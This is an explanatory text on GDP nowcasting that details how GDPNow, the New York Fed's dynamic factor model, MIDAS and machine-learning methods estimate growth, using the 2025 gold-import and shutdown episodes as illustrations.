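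GDPNow's estimate was 3.9 percent on 26 September and stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 percent through 6 November. The Atlanta Fed postponed scheduled updates when there was nothing to add. The model received the ISM surveys, existing home sales, the Treasury's monthly statement and, on 24 October, one consumer price report. On 30 October, when the advance estimate should have come out, GDPNow's estimate was still 3.9 percent. It had barely moved in the month since the quarter ended because the latest data for most series were still from August or earlier.

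Private forecasters filled the gap with assumptions. Early in the shutdown, Continuum Economics, in *U.S. Q3 GDP heading for a rise of 2.3%*, assumed that real consumer spending had risen 0.2 percent in September and predicted growth of 2.3 percent, when GDPNow stood at 3.8. The blog Calculated Risk (2025), in *Q3 GDP Tracking*, reported that the latest estimates from Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were both 2.8 percent on 3 October. Goldman Sachs raised its estimate to 3.3 percent in the middle of the month, while Bank of America's was unchanged on 31 October. The forecasters had largely the same public data, so much of the spread of more than a point and a half must have come from their methods and their guesses about the missing months.

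When the agencies reopened, the estimates started to move again. GDPNow reached 4.2 percent on 19 November after the delayed trade report for August. Consumer spending was then weaker than expected. According to Calculated Risk, Bank of America's economists cut their estimate of consumption growth for the quarter by only a tenth of a point in late November, to 3.1 percent, explaining that July and August weigh more than September. A larger change came on 5 December, when BEA published September's consumer spending. GDPNow's estimate of consumption growth fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percent, and its estimate of GDP growth fell from 3.8 to 3.5 percent. By the monthly weights, September consumption growth 0.3 point below the model's expectation would produce that fall in the consumption estimate if nothing else changed.

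That day Goldman Sachs also lowered its estimate from 3.8 to 3.5 percent, while Bank of America raised its estimate from 2.8 to 3.0 percent because of strong durable-goods orders in September (Calculated Risk listed both). GDPNow's last estimate, on 16 December, was again 3.5 percent.

BEA's first estimate was 4.3 percent. A month later, *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) raised it to 4.4. The model was closer on 19 November than on 16 December, when it had four more weeks of data. More data reduce the error on average, but any single report can push an estimate away from the figure BEA later publishes.

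The backlog also distorted estimates for the next quarter. On 5 January 2026, after the fourth quarter had ended, GDPNow still had no trade data for any month of it, as would normally be the case about halfway through a quarter. The October trade report came out on 8 January with some other releases, and the estimate doubled from 2.7 to 5.4 percent in one update. The November report lowered it to 4.2 percent on 29 January, and the December report lowered it to 3.0 percent on 19 February. These estimates were all backcasts, since the quarter had ended, but they varied as much as those the model made in August and September 2026, while the quarter it was estimating was still under way.

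## Estimating growth component by component

The October trade report could move GDPNow's estimate so far in January 2026 because the model forecasts net exports and other components separately, then adds them up. The model's main tool is the bridge equation, the method of Klein and Sojo's 1989 paper. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* in 1996, Preston Miller and Daniel Chin published a related method that averages forecasts from monthly data with forecasts from a purely quarterly model. Patrick Higgins, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, adapted these techniques when he developed GDPNow in 2011, and the bank has put its estimates online since 2014. Higgins's slides *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times* (2025) give the numbers behind the estimate for the third quarter of 2025.

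### One component from start to finish

Business structures are the offices, factories and warehouses that firms put up. BEA estimates most of this investment from the Census Bureau's monthly construction figures, adjusted for building costs. From 1985 to mid-2025, quarterly growth in the adjusted construction data had a correlation of 0.97 with growth in the GDP component, excluding mines and oil wells.

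A bridge equation turns that relationship into a forecast. In October 2025 the one for structures was

growth in structures investment = 0.95 + 0.97 × growth in construction spending

with both growth rates in logarithms and at annual rates. If the monthly data tracked the component perfectly, the constant would be 0 and the slope 1, so this equation changes the construction figure only a little. (The slope and the correlation happen to be the same number here.)

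The equation needs construction spending for all three months of the quarter. In early October 2025 the data ended in July, because the government shutdown had stopped the August report, so GDPNow had to forecast August and September. It did this with a common factor, a monthly index of economic momentum drawn from 126 data series, on which zero means average. The factor stood at −0.14 for August and −0.31 for September. Another regression, called a factor-augmented autoregression, converted it into a construction forecast:

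construction growth this month = 0.59 + 10.62 × factor + a weighted sum of growth in the previous four months

A factor of −0.31 takes 10.62 × 0.31 = 3.3 points off September's growth at an annual rate, or about 0.27 percent off the month's spending. With both missing months filled in, construction spending fell at an annual rate of 6.8 percent in the quarter. By the monthly weights used earlier, the weak factor directly explains only about 0.7 point of that fall. The rest came mostly from construction data that were already public. The bridge equation then gives

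0.95 + 0.97 × (−6.8) = −5.6 percent

Oil and gas wells have their own monthly indicator, the Federal Reserve's index of drilling activity, and the forecast for them was −6.8 percent. Mining has no monthly indicator, so GDPNow extrapolated it from its own past and got −67.5 percent. Weighting the three pieces by their shares of spending gives

0.91 × (−5.6) + 0.08 × (−6.8) + 0.01 × (−67.5) = −6.3 percent

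Mining makes up only one percent of the component but accounts for 0.7 point of the decline, and its forecast is the only one not based on current data.

### Combining monthly and quarterly forecasts

GDPNow also forecasts most components from the GDP figures for earlier quarters, using a vector autoregression. This is a set of regressions that predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables. GDPNow's version uses the previous five quarters of 13 components, so each regression has 65 coefficients and a constant. Forty years of quarterly data provide only 160 observations, too few to estimate that many coefficients reliably. GDPNow therefore uses a Bayesian version, which starts from simple default values for the coefficients and moves away from them only as far as the data justify. For business structures in the third quarter of 2025, this model predicted a fall of 1.7 percent.

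The model then averages the two forecasts:

component forecast = w × bridge forecast + (1 − w) × quarterly forecast

GDPNow estimates w by regressing the component's past growth on both forecasts, constraining the two weights to add up to one. Since January 2023 this regression has given more influence to recent quarters, mainly to raise the weight on monthly data for goods trade, according to the list of model changes in the Atlanta Fed's *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025). For structures in early October, w was 0.875 and the weighted average of the forecasts was −5.8 percent. The component is 2.9 percent of GDP, so this took 0.17 percentage point off estimated GDP growth.

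The weight on the monthly data changes a lot over a quarter. The table, based on Higgins's slides, compares the weights on the day of the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 with those on a day shortly after the quarter ended.

| Component | Main monthly data | Bridge weight, 31 July | Bridge weight, 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods; consumer services | Consumer spending, retail sales, car sales | 1.00 | 1.00 |
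| Equipment | Factory shipments, trade in capital goods | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Business structures | Construction spending, drilling | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Intellectual property | Employment in related industries | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Housing | Housing starts, home sales, construction | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Inventories | Stocks of manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Goods exports; goods imports | Trade reports | 0.12 | 1.00 |
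| Services exports; services imports | Trade reports | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Federal government | Treasury statement, federal employment | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| State and local government | Government employment, construction | 0.46 | 0.94 |

GDPNow always gives the monthly data on consumer spending a weight of one because BEA publishes that component every month. In July, its first estimate for goods trade came almost entirely from the pattern of past quarters. The model follows BEA's procedure loosely at the start of a quarter and closely at the end, except for federal spending, for which the monthly data are a poor guide even then.

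The last step combines the 13 forecasts using BEA's chain-weighting formulas. In the 1 October 2025 estimate, consumption contributed 2.21 percentage points, net exports 0.59, equipment 0.43, inventories 0.37, government 0.31 and intellectual property 0.30, while structures subtracted 0.17 and housing 0.20. The total is 3.84, which the Atlanta Fed published as 3.8 percent.

### Why inventories are harder

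Inventory investment is close to zero as a share of GDP, but its contribution to quarterly growth varied more than that of all consumer spending between 2000 and 2019 (a standard deviation of 1.33 points versus 1.18). Growth depends on the change in inventory investment, so inventories can reduce growth even when they are not falling. If firms add $50 billion to inventories in one quarter and nothing in the next, that subtracts $50 billion from the change in GDP.

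The monthly data measure inventory investment poorly. GDPNow starts from the book value of inventories in manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade. BEA does not publish its price adjustment to those values until the GDP release, so the model forecasts most of it from producer prices. Higgins (2025) noted in *The Switch* that the monthly reports omit farms, utilities, builders and some wholesalers, which hold a little more than 20 percent of all inventories.

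On 3 October 2025 the monthly data implied that firms were reducing their stocks by $2 billion at an annual rate, while the quarterly model implied that they were adding $36 billion. In terms of GDP growth, the two forecasts were contributions of 0.3 and 1.0 point. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15 the average is

0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.4 point

The two forecasts of growth in structures differed by 4.6 percentage points, but this changed estimated GDP growth by only about 0.13 point. The gap for inventories was about five times as large, and so was the effect of choosing the wrong weights.

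Higgins has tried a third inventory forecast, based on factory production. Goods output in GDP usually rises and falls with manufacturing production, with a correlation of 0.76 from 1972 to 2024. If the model's components imply much more goods output than factories seem to have produced, its inventory figure is probably too high. For the third quarter of 2025, this method implied that inventories would subtract 0.7 point from growth. But its past accuracy justified a weight of only 0.11, and including it would have lowered the combined forecast from 0.4 to 0.2 point. The standard model leaves it out. Higgins (2017) compared GDPNow's inventory forecast with other forecasters' and concluded that experience gave no confidence that either would be very accurate.

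### The first quarter of 2025: gold

Economists subtract imports when calculating GDP because consumption, investment and inventories already include imported goods. An imported car adds to consumer spending when a household buys it, or to inventories if it stays on the dealer's lot, and the subtraction cancels the addition. If the import appears in the trade data but not in the spending or inventory data, the GDP estimate will be too low.

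That happened with gold early in 2025, when owners moved bullion from foreign vaults to American ones before expected tariffs. Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, which accounted for 60 percent of the widening in the goods deficit, as the Atlanta Fed later explained. BEA removes such gold when it converts the trade data into exports and imports for GDP, because it is not consumption or investment as the accounts define them, but GDPNow did not remove it.

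The distortion was hard to spot because the Census Bureau files large gold bars under finished metal shapes, so its gold category barely moved. The advance trade report, which comes out about a week before the full one, includes the bars in the broad category of industrial supplies and materials. When that report came out on 28 February, GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter dropped from 2.3 to −1.5 percent. The full report, with BEA's measure of gold, followed on 6 March.

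That day the Atlanta Fed published a second version of the model, which removed gold from both exports and imports. (One of Higgins's slides gives the date as early April, but another slide, the Atlanta Fed's article and its list of model changes all give 6 March.) On 12 March the standard model's estimate was −1.6 percent and the gold-adjusted model's was 0.4 percent.

Higgins worked out in April how large the effect could be. Gold imports averaged $29.1 billion a month in January and February. If they had stayed at that level in March, the quarter's average would have been $22.2 billion a month higher than the previous quarter's, or $266 billion higher at an annual rate. That is about 0.9 percent of GDP, which multiplied by four gives 3.6 points of annualised growth. The actual gap between the two versions was a little more than half of that, partly because the model implicitly forecast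 lower gold imports in March and partly because its trade forecast did not rely wholly on the monthly data.

Bank forecasts, like the adjusted version, were evidence that the standard estimate was too low. *Q1 GDP Tracking* (Calculated Risk, 2025) listed mid-March estimates of 1.9 percent from Bank of America and 1.3 percent from Goldman Sachs. BEA's first estimate, on 30 April, was −0.3 percent, so the banks were right to doubt the standard model but too optimistic.

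### The first quarter of 2025: medicines

On the day before the release, the final estimates were −2.7 percent from the standard model and −1.5 percent from the gold-adjusted one. The gold adjustment halved the error relative to the release, from 2.4 percentage points to 1.2. The table compares the contributions to growth in the final estimates with BEA's figures as of September 2025, by which time BEA had revised the quarter's growth to −0.6 percent.

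| Contribution to growth (percentage points) | Standard GDPNow | Gold-adjusted GDPNow | BEA, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Fixed investment | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Government | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| Net exports | −5.26 | −4.05 | −4.68 |
| Inventories | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.58 |
| GDP growth | −2.7 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

With gold excluded, GDPNow slightly underestimated how much trade reduced growth. The large remaining error was in inventories, where the model's estimate was 2.3 points too low. Firms had also been importing ordinary goods before the tariffs, and many of these were sitting in warehouses.

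Medicines were the clearest case. Pharmaceutical imports surged, but the Census Bureau's survey showed almost no increase in inventories at the wholesalers that would normally hold them. BEA judged that the drugs must be in stock somewhere, so in its first estimate it adjusted March's inventories to match the imports, and it explained the adjustment in the release. In Higgins's charts, stocks at wholesalers of nondurable goods rose in March by more than $16 billion in BEA's figures and by less than half a billion in the Census Bureau's. Before March 2025 the two series had been nearly identical.

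An extra $16 billion of stocks in one quarter is $64 billion at an annual rate, which adds roughly 0.85 point to annualised growth in an economy of about $30 trillion. That is a bit more than a third of GDPNow's inventory error. No monthly report contained the adjustment, so a model that mimics BEA's usual calculations could not reproduce it. A forecaster who reasoned that imported drugs must end up in somebody's stocks might have anticipated it.

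A week before the release, Higgins compared the model's implied output of goods with factory production and suspected that even the gold-adjusted forecast was slightly too pessimistic. On 24 April that forecast was −0.4 percent, almost exactly what BEA would announce. The advance trade report on 29 April then showed another jump in imports and lowered the contribution of net exports from −2.85 to −4.05 points. This was closer to BEA's eventual figure for trade, but GDPNow had no matching increase in inventories, so its estimate of GDP growth became less accurate.

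The adjustment caused trouble again two months later. By June, GDPNow's calculations implied that firms had added $97 billion to their stocks in the first quarter, at an annual rate and in 2017 prices. BEA's third estimate put the figure at $160 billion. The higher figure implied a larger slowdown in stockbuilding in the second quarter, and adding it to the model on 27 June lowered estimated second-quarter growth by 1.08 points. Other new data offset part of this, and GDPNow's final estimate for that quarter was 2.9 percent, 0.1 point below BEA's first figure.

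### Changes to the model

The March 2025 correction was only the second time the Atlanta Fed had changed GDPNow mid-quarter, after the pandemic in 2020. The bank kept publishing the standard estimate next to the gold-adjusted one, which left a record of how each had done. The gold-adjusted version replaced the standard one on 30 April 2025.

The correction subtracts BEA's measure of gold from exports and imports. The advance trade report still does not show gold separately, so the model discards that report's figures for all industrial supplies and forecasts the category from trade in other goods and the Chicago Fed's index of national activity. This loses some information about steel, chemicals and oil. Swiss export statistics could have revealed the gold earlier, since Swiss shipments to the United States rose to $17.2 billion in January 2025 from under $400 million a year before, but Higgins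 preferred to use only US government sources.

Earlier changes also responded to particular failures. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow's Forecast* (2018) described how GDPNow's estimate jumped from 4.2 to 5.4 percent after the manufacturing survey on 1 February 2018, then fell to 4.0 percent the next day after the employment report. The factor model treated any gap between a survey and the rest of the economy as a one-off, when such gaps tend to persist. If the survey had been running stronger than other data for months, each new reading pushed the factor up again until the other data arrived. From April 2018 the model allowed for persistent gaps, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. On 3 February 2025 the survey and a construction report lifted the estimate from 2.9 to 3.9 percent, and it was back at 3.0 percent a day later.

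In April 2020 the Atlanta Fed stopped replacing extreme values in the data behind the factor, because the model had begun to classify some of the pandemic's real effects as outliers. Two years later it added terms to its equations for the first months of the pandemic, so that the collapse and rebound of 2020 would not distort forecasts for ordinary months. More elaborate equations have not always made the forecasts more accurate. In October 2017 the Atlanta Fed began using more of the early reports, split consumer services into five categories instead of two and revised the inventory calculation. For the third quarter of 2017, the new version predicted 2.3 percent and the old one 2.5 percent, and the Atlanta Fed (2017) reported that the old one had been more accurate.

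The Atlanta Fed updated its list of modifications again on 23 December 2025, the day it began estimating fourth-quarter growth, according to the copy of its page in InsuranceNewsNet's *LATEST THIRD-QUARTER GDP GROWTH ESTIMATE 4.6 PERCENT WED, 26 AUG 2026* (2026). When the October trade report came out on 8 January 2026, GDPNow's estimate of the contribution of net exports to growth rose from −0.30 to 1.97 percentage points. In the newsletter post *Is Atlanta Fed GDPNow broken again?*, Cetina pointed to a surge in exports of gold and other precious metals, such as silver and platinum, and argued that the 2025 correction may have been too narrow. The model was already removing gold but not silver, which BEA later excluded from that quarter's exports.

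Metals were probably not the main reason for the final miss, though. By GDPNow's last estimate, on 19 February, the contribution of net exports had fallen to 0.02 percentage point. That estimate put growth at 3.0 percent, and BEA announced 1.4 percent. The government shutdown, which took a full point off growth, looks more important. On 18 February, GDPNow still had total government spending growing at 1.4 percent, which would add about 0.2 point to GDP growth.

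### The case for and against

A component model shows how each part of GDP contributes to the estimate, including changes that offset each other. On 4 September 2025, GDPNow's estimate stayed at 3.0 percent after a trade report, a services survey and car sales data. Consumption's contribution rose from 1.18 to 1.44 percentage points and equipment's from 0.47 to 0.58, but the contribution of net exports fell from 0.69 to 0.28. A central banker would draw different conclusions from weak consumption than from heavy machinery imports, even if GDP growth were the same in both cases.

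The component detail was useful even in the first quarter of 2025, because a reader could set aside trade, inventories and government and look at what households and firms were buying. The final estimates for household and business spending imply that private domestic purchases grew about 2.3 percent, compared with BEA's September 2025 figure of 1.9 percent. The gold distortion did not affect this measure, which gave a much better idea of the economy's momentum than the headline of −2.7 percent. Outsiders can make this kind of check because the Atlanta Fed publishes a spreadsheet with the data and parameters behind each estimate, although it does not share the code.

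Following the GDP accounts also limits what the model can learn from the data. Employment reports and business surveys play little direct part in calculating GDP, so for most components GDPNow uses them only to fill in missing months, and their influence shrinks as the monthly data arrive. If hiring is strong while measured spending is weak, the estimate from this kind of model follows the spending data. This is more useful for predicting BEA's announcement than for judging how fast output really grew.

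The import figures of early September 2025 show how GDPNow differs from models that work from the general pattern of the data. According to Higgins, the surge in imports slightly raised the New York Fed's estimate, because imports tend to grow when the economy does. In GDPNow, the same surge lowered the contribution of net exports. Imports do accompany strong demand, and they also have to be subtracted in calculating GDP, but the subtraction is correct only if the model also counts the imported goods in consumption, investment or inventories. GDPNow forecasts its components largely separately, so its import and inventory forecasts can be inconsistent. Higgins describes this as a deliberate choice to give up some internal consistency in return for accuracy. The resulting error is small in most quarters, but it was large when firms rushed to import before the tariffs.

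Unusual source data can distort any nowcast, but component models are especially vulnerable because they pass a strange figure through an accounting formula at nearly its full weight. A model with many indicators can discount a single series that disagrees with the others. Forecasters can reduce this risk by investigating odd figures, for example by calling a bullion dealer or finding out where drug shipments went. But their judgement can also bias the estimate toward their hopes and habits. The Atlanta Fed doesn't adjust its estimates by hand, which makes its errors easier to study.

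Higgins thinks the component approach probably improves relative to other methods as the GDP release gets closer. The model's weights support this, since by the end of the quarter it relies mostly on monthly data that BEA will also use. For forecasts further ahead, he thinks a simple model of total GDP might do better, because errors in forecasting the components can outweigh the benefit of the detail. He does not treat this pattern as a general rule, because adding up the parts does not always forecast employment and unemployment better at short horizons. In October 2025, Higgins also warned that estimates of GDP growth were probably more uncertain than in 2023–24 or before the pandemic, because consumption, trade and inventories had become more volatile.

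## Updating one estimate from many indicators

GDPNow uses separate equations for each component of GDP. A dynamic factor model instead uses the fact that most economic series rise and fall together. It treats retail sales, payrolls, factory surveys and GDP itself as imperfect measures of a few shared factors, so any new figure can change the estimate of GDP growth.

### The two equations

With a single common movement, called a factor, the model consists of

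measurement equation: yᵢ(t) = μᵢ + λᵢ f(t) + eᵢ(t)

transition equation: f(t) = φ f(t − 1) + u(t)

The measurement equation holds for every series i in every month t. Growth in retail sales, for example, equals its usual rate μ, plus the factor f times a loading λ, plus a remainder e specific to retail sales. The loading measures how strongly retail sales follow the factor. The transition equation describes how the factor moves from month to month. If φ is 0.8 and the factor is one unit above average in July, the model predicts that it will be 0.8 units above average in August and 0.64 in September. The shock u is the part of each month's factor that the previous month's value doesn't predict.

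The forecaster cannot observe f and has to infer it from the series that follow it. The method that Giannone, Reichlin and Small introduced in 2008 does this in two steps. First, the forecaster computes principal components, the weighted averages that capture most of the series' common variation, from only the months for which every series is available. The forecaster uses these as a first guess at the factors to estimate λ and φ. The second step re-estimates the factors from all the data, including the incomplete months. Later versions repeat the two steps until the estimates barely change.

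The 2008 model used around 200 series, many of them detailed breakdowns from the same report, such as output in particular industries. Bańbura and colleagues used only 24 headline series in their model of US GDP, and they kept to one factor because a second gave similar results. They report that detailed series hardly improve the estimate but do not harm it, since the model gives little weight to a series that adds nothing.

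### The Kalman filter and missing figures

The second step uses the Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of something unobserved whenever a reading arrives. For each month, the filter predicts the factor from the previous month's estimate and calculates how uncertain that prediction is. It then uses the measurement equation to calculate what each series should show if the prediction is right, compares these figures with the actual ones, and moves its estimate of the factor toward the value that the actual figures imply. The move is larger if the series is reliable or the prediction was uncertain. A second pass, the smoother, works backward through the months, so that August's data also improve the estimate for July.

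If a series has no figure for some month, the filter skips the comparison for that series and uses the rest, so the ragged edge needs no extra equations. On 28 October 2026, when September's construction figure was still missing, a factor model would have estimated September's factor from retail sales and the other available series, then used construction's loading to estimate the missing figure.

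Quarterly series fit in the same way. The model includes an unobserved monthly GDP growth rate. The official quarterly growth rate is a weighted sum of five of these monthly rates, with the weights derived earlier (1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3). It is recorded in the last month of each quarter and treated as missing in the other two. The filter skips these gaps, just as it skips those at the end of a series that is published late. It can also handle series that begin late, which helps in emerging economies where statisticians began collecting some data only recently.

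### Surprises and their weights

When new data come out, the estimate of GDP growth changes according to

new estimate = old estimate + Σ wⱼ × (released figureⱼ − expected figureⱼ) + effect of revised data

The sum runs over all the new figures. The term in brackets is the surprise, and the weight w depends on how closely the series follows GDP and on what is already known from the other series. If a figure matches its expected value, it does not change the estimate, however good or bad the figure is. The last term is needed because agencies often revise August's figure when they publish September's.

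A strong release can lower the estimate if the model had predicted an even stronger figure, or if the agency cut its figures for earlier months by enough to outweigh the strong new one.

A small example shows how the weights work. Suppose that before any data arrive, a forecaster's estimate of GDP growth is 2 percent with a variance of 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, each indicator measures GDP growth directly but with some random noise. If V is the variance of the current estimate and N the variance of the noise, the weight and the new variance are

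w = V / (V + N)

new variance = (1 − w) × V

A survey with a noise variance of 4 arrives first, followed by production data with a noise variance of 1.

| Release | Reading | Expected | Surprise | Weight | New estimate | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | | 2 | 4 |
| Survey | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 / (4 + 4) = 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
| Production | 2.4 | 3 | −0.6 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3 | 2.6 | 2/3 |

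The production reading of 2.4 is higher than the 2 percent the forecaster started with, but it lowers the estimate because the survey had raised the expected reading to 3. If the production data had come out first, the same reading would have raised the estimate to 2.32.

Now a second survey arrives, just as noisy as the first. Its weight is

(2/3) / (2/3 + 4) = 1/7

If the second survey also reads 4, the estimate rises by only 0.2 point, compared with a full point for the first. The second survey is as good as the first, but it changes the estimate less because the forecaster already knows more. This is why surveys matter early in a quarter and count for little in a backcast. In the New York Fed staff report *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, O’Keeffe and Petrova (2025) measured this effect in two factor models over 75 quarters. In both, the combined weight on surveys fell to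 about zero by the end of the quarter.

The final estimate is the same whatever order the releases arrive in. If production comes first and the survey second, the estimate goes from 2 to 2.32 and then to 2.6, the same final value as before. The order does change how much of the movement is attributed to each release. The survey adds 1.0 point if it comes first and 0.28 if it comes second, so a reported contribution of one point from surveys partly reflects when they were released.

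The example assumes that the noise in one indicator is unrelated to the noise in another. If pessimism among managers adds noise to both surveys, the second should get a weight below 1/7. Factor models can allow for this by including a separate factor for surveys.

### The New York Fed Staff Nowcast

The New York Fed has published a nowcast from a dynamic factor model since April 2016. It paused publication from September 2021 to September 2023 because the pandemic's extreme figures had made the model hard to estimate. It was still publishing in October 2026, when Econbrowser plotted its October 23 estimate next to GDPNow's. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) describe the current version in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*.

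The model has 35 series, three of them quarterly, with data from 1985 onward. All the series load on a global factor. Surveys also load on a "soft" factor, employment data on a labour factor, and prices and dollar values on a nominal factor. A fifth factor operates only from March to September 2020, to absorb the effects of the pandemic. The model lets average GDP growth drift slowly, to account for its decline in the early 2000s.

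New York Fed staff re-estimate the model on the first Wednesday of each quarter and publish a new figure every Friday. They began estimating growth for the first quarter of 2023 in early December 2022, so the series for each quarter starts as a forecast and ends as a backcast. GDPNow starts its estimates for a quarter about eight weeks later. The New York Fed also publishes bands that should contain the official figure 50 and 68 percent of the time, and it breaks each week's change down by type of data. In the update of 7 July 2023, for example, the estimate fell by 0.6 percentage point because factory surveys and trade data were weaker than the model had predicted, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Surprises can offset each other. On 19 September 2025, the two regional factory surveys cancelled each other out and retail sales raised the estimate slightly, from 2.08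 to 2.10 percent, as reported in investingLive's *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%* (2025).

The table shows how much each type of data contributed to the movement of the estimate in two periods, in percent.

| Source of movement | 2017–2019 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 21.3 | 22.7 |
| Labour market | 13.7 | 18.5 |
| Retail sales and consumption | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| Manufacturing | 10.8 | 8.6 |
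| Prices | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Housing and construction | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| International trade | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| Income | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Revised data | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| Re-estimated parameters | 6.3 | 19.0 |

Before the pandemic, surveys moved the estimate more than consumption and trade data together. Afterwards, nearly a fifth of the movement came from changes in the model's parameters, including changes in which past figures it classified as outliers. The estimate also moved more than five times as much in an average quarter as it had before the pandemic.

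The simplest factor model keeps the noise variances fixed, but Version 2.0 lets them vary. If one series keeps producing large surprises, the model raises that series' noise variance, which lowers its weight. If many related series produce large surprises at once, the model instead raises the variance of their common factor, which raises their weights. The model can also treat a single extreme figure as an outlier, multiplying the standard deviation of its shock by 2 to 5. In the example above, doubling the standard deviation of the production noise would raise its variance from 1 to 4 and cut the weight on production from 2/3 to 1/3.

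The staff reconstructed what this version would have shown in the spring of 2020. In mid-April the estimate for the second quarter was about −16 percent. The April employment report, with a loss of some 20 million jobs, then lowered it to −143.1 percent. GDP cannot shrink at an annual rate of more than 100 percent, but a linear model has no such limit. A week later, a better survey result and the reclassification of some outliers raised the estimate to −105.4 percent. The final estimate was −36.6 percent, and BEA announced −32.9. The 68 percent band was only 2.8 points wide by then, so BEA's figure fell outside it. Real-time estimates could have been worse than these, because the staff designed the pandemic factor after they had seen the pandemic.

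### MIDAS and mixed-frequency vector autoregressions

A mixed-data sampling regression, or MIDAS, predicts quarterly growth directly from monthly or daily figures. A bridge equation first combines the months of a quarter with fixed weights, while MIDAS estimates how much each month or day should count. A quarter has more than 60 trading days, too many for separate coefficients, so the forecaster makes the weights follow a curve with two parameters. One common choice gives the m-th most recent figure a weight proportional to exp(θ₁m + θ₂m²). If the latest month is missing, the forecaster shifts the series forward so that the last available figure takes its place. The coefficients then depend on how old the data are, so the forecaster estimates a new equation whenever the gap changes. A basic MIDAS regression can handle only a few indicators, so forecasters often average the forecasts from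 many small ones.

A mixed-frequency vector autoregression works like GDPNow's quarterly model but combines monthly and quarterly series. Some forecasters treat GDP as a monthly series with gaps and apply the Kalman filter, as in a factor model. Others use "blocking", which keeps the model quarterly and splits each monthly indicator into three series, one for each month of the quarter. These models can capture a direct link between two series, such as housing permits and later construction, that a few common factors might miss. But the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of variables, so forecasters either use Bayesian methods, as GDPNow does, or average several small models.

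### Partial models and accounting rules

Bańbura and colleagues call bridge equations and MIDAS "partial" models because they do not describe the indicators and GDP jointly. A forecaster using them therefore has no expected value for the next release that is consistent with the GDP estimate. Without one, the forecaster cannot explain a change in the estimate as the release's surprise (its difference from the expected value) multiplied by a weight.

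This criticism applies less to GDPNow than to a bare bridge equation. When an actual figure replaces GDPNow's forecast for a missing month, the estimate moves in proportion to the difference between the two, which is effectively the surprise in the data.

One argument against standard factor models is that they ignore the arithmetic of GDP. O'Keeffe and Petrova found that in the New York Fed's model, unexpectedly high imports raise the estimate on average instead of lowering it. The model also gives consumer spending a small weight relative to its share of GDP, and weights each month of the quarter much the same, although growth in the first month has the largest effect on the quarter's growth.

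An alternative approach takes GDP out of the factor model. The factors jointly predict consumption, investment, government spending, exports, imports and inventories, and the model then combines these six components according to their shares of GDP. High imports can still raise the estimate of consumption through the factors, but the model also subtracts imports when it calculates GDP.

Both approaches missed growth in the first quarter of 2025 by about 2.9 percentage points, in opposite directions. On 18 April, the standard model's estimate was 2.58 percent and the component-based factor model's was −3.16 percent. BEA announced −0.3 percent twelve days later. The standard model's estimate largely failed to reflect the rush to import before the tariffs. The component-based model subtracted the imports, and January's figure alone lowered its estimate by 2.01 points, but its GDP arithmetic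 included no monthly inventory data to show where the goods had gone.

Before the release, O'Keeffe and Petrova calculated that if all the surprise imports had gone into inventories, their estimate would have been −0.79 percent. That was the most accurate of the three figures, and it depended on an economist's reasoning about inventories. Over 2006–2024, the accounting rule reduced the factor model's typical error by about 15 percent. The rule gives trade the right sign, but it also makes the estimate more sensitive to mistakes about inventories.

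### Machine learning

In an ordinary factor model, a surprise twice as large moves the estimate twice as far. Machine-learning models can drop that restriction and, for example, give a fall in employment more weight when credit is already tight. *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025), a review, finds that such methods help most when relationships have thresholds or change often, or when weekly and daily data are central. Factor models remain competitive when one stable common movement dominates and the ragged edge is a serious problem. This suggests that machine learning is less useful on dates when many monthly figures are missing, because many of these methods need a complete set of inputs, so the forecaster has to fill the gaps first. A change in a machine-learning estimate is also no longer a simple sum of weighted surprises, so the forecaster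 has to run a separate analysis of how much each input contributed to explain it.

Researchers disagree about how well factor models handle large data sets. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which uses machine learning to nowcast Singapore's GDP growth, argues that traditional models lose accuracy as the number of variables grows. Bańbura and colleagues had found that adding series did no harm. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas in which machine-learning versions of MIDAS beat factor models on the same data. These versions penalise large coefficients, so one regression can include many indicators. *Nowcasting and aggregation* applies the method to 19 euro area countries at once, using the data available on each date.

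Another approach uses a factor model to train a neural network. For each past vintage of the data, *MACROCAST* (2026) estimates a factor model with up to three factors and uses it with random shocks to generate artificial economic histories. The network trains on these histories, which contain nothing published after the vintage, so it cannot learn the real outcome in training.

### Text read by language models

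A language model can turn written text into a number that a nowcast uses in the same way as a survey result. *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (2025) did this with Reddit posts to estimate inflation and unemployment, not GDP. If such numbers are timely but noisy, they should be most useful in the first weeks of a quarter, when little other data is available. This is also why the first survey in the example had a weight of 1/2 and the later one 1/7.

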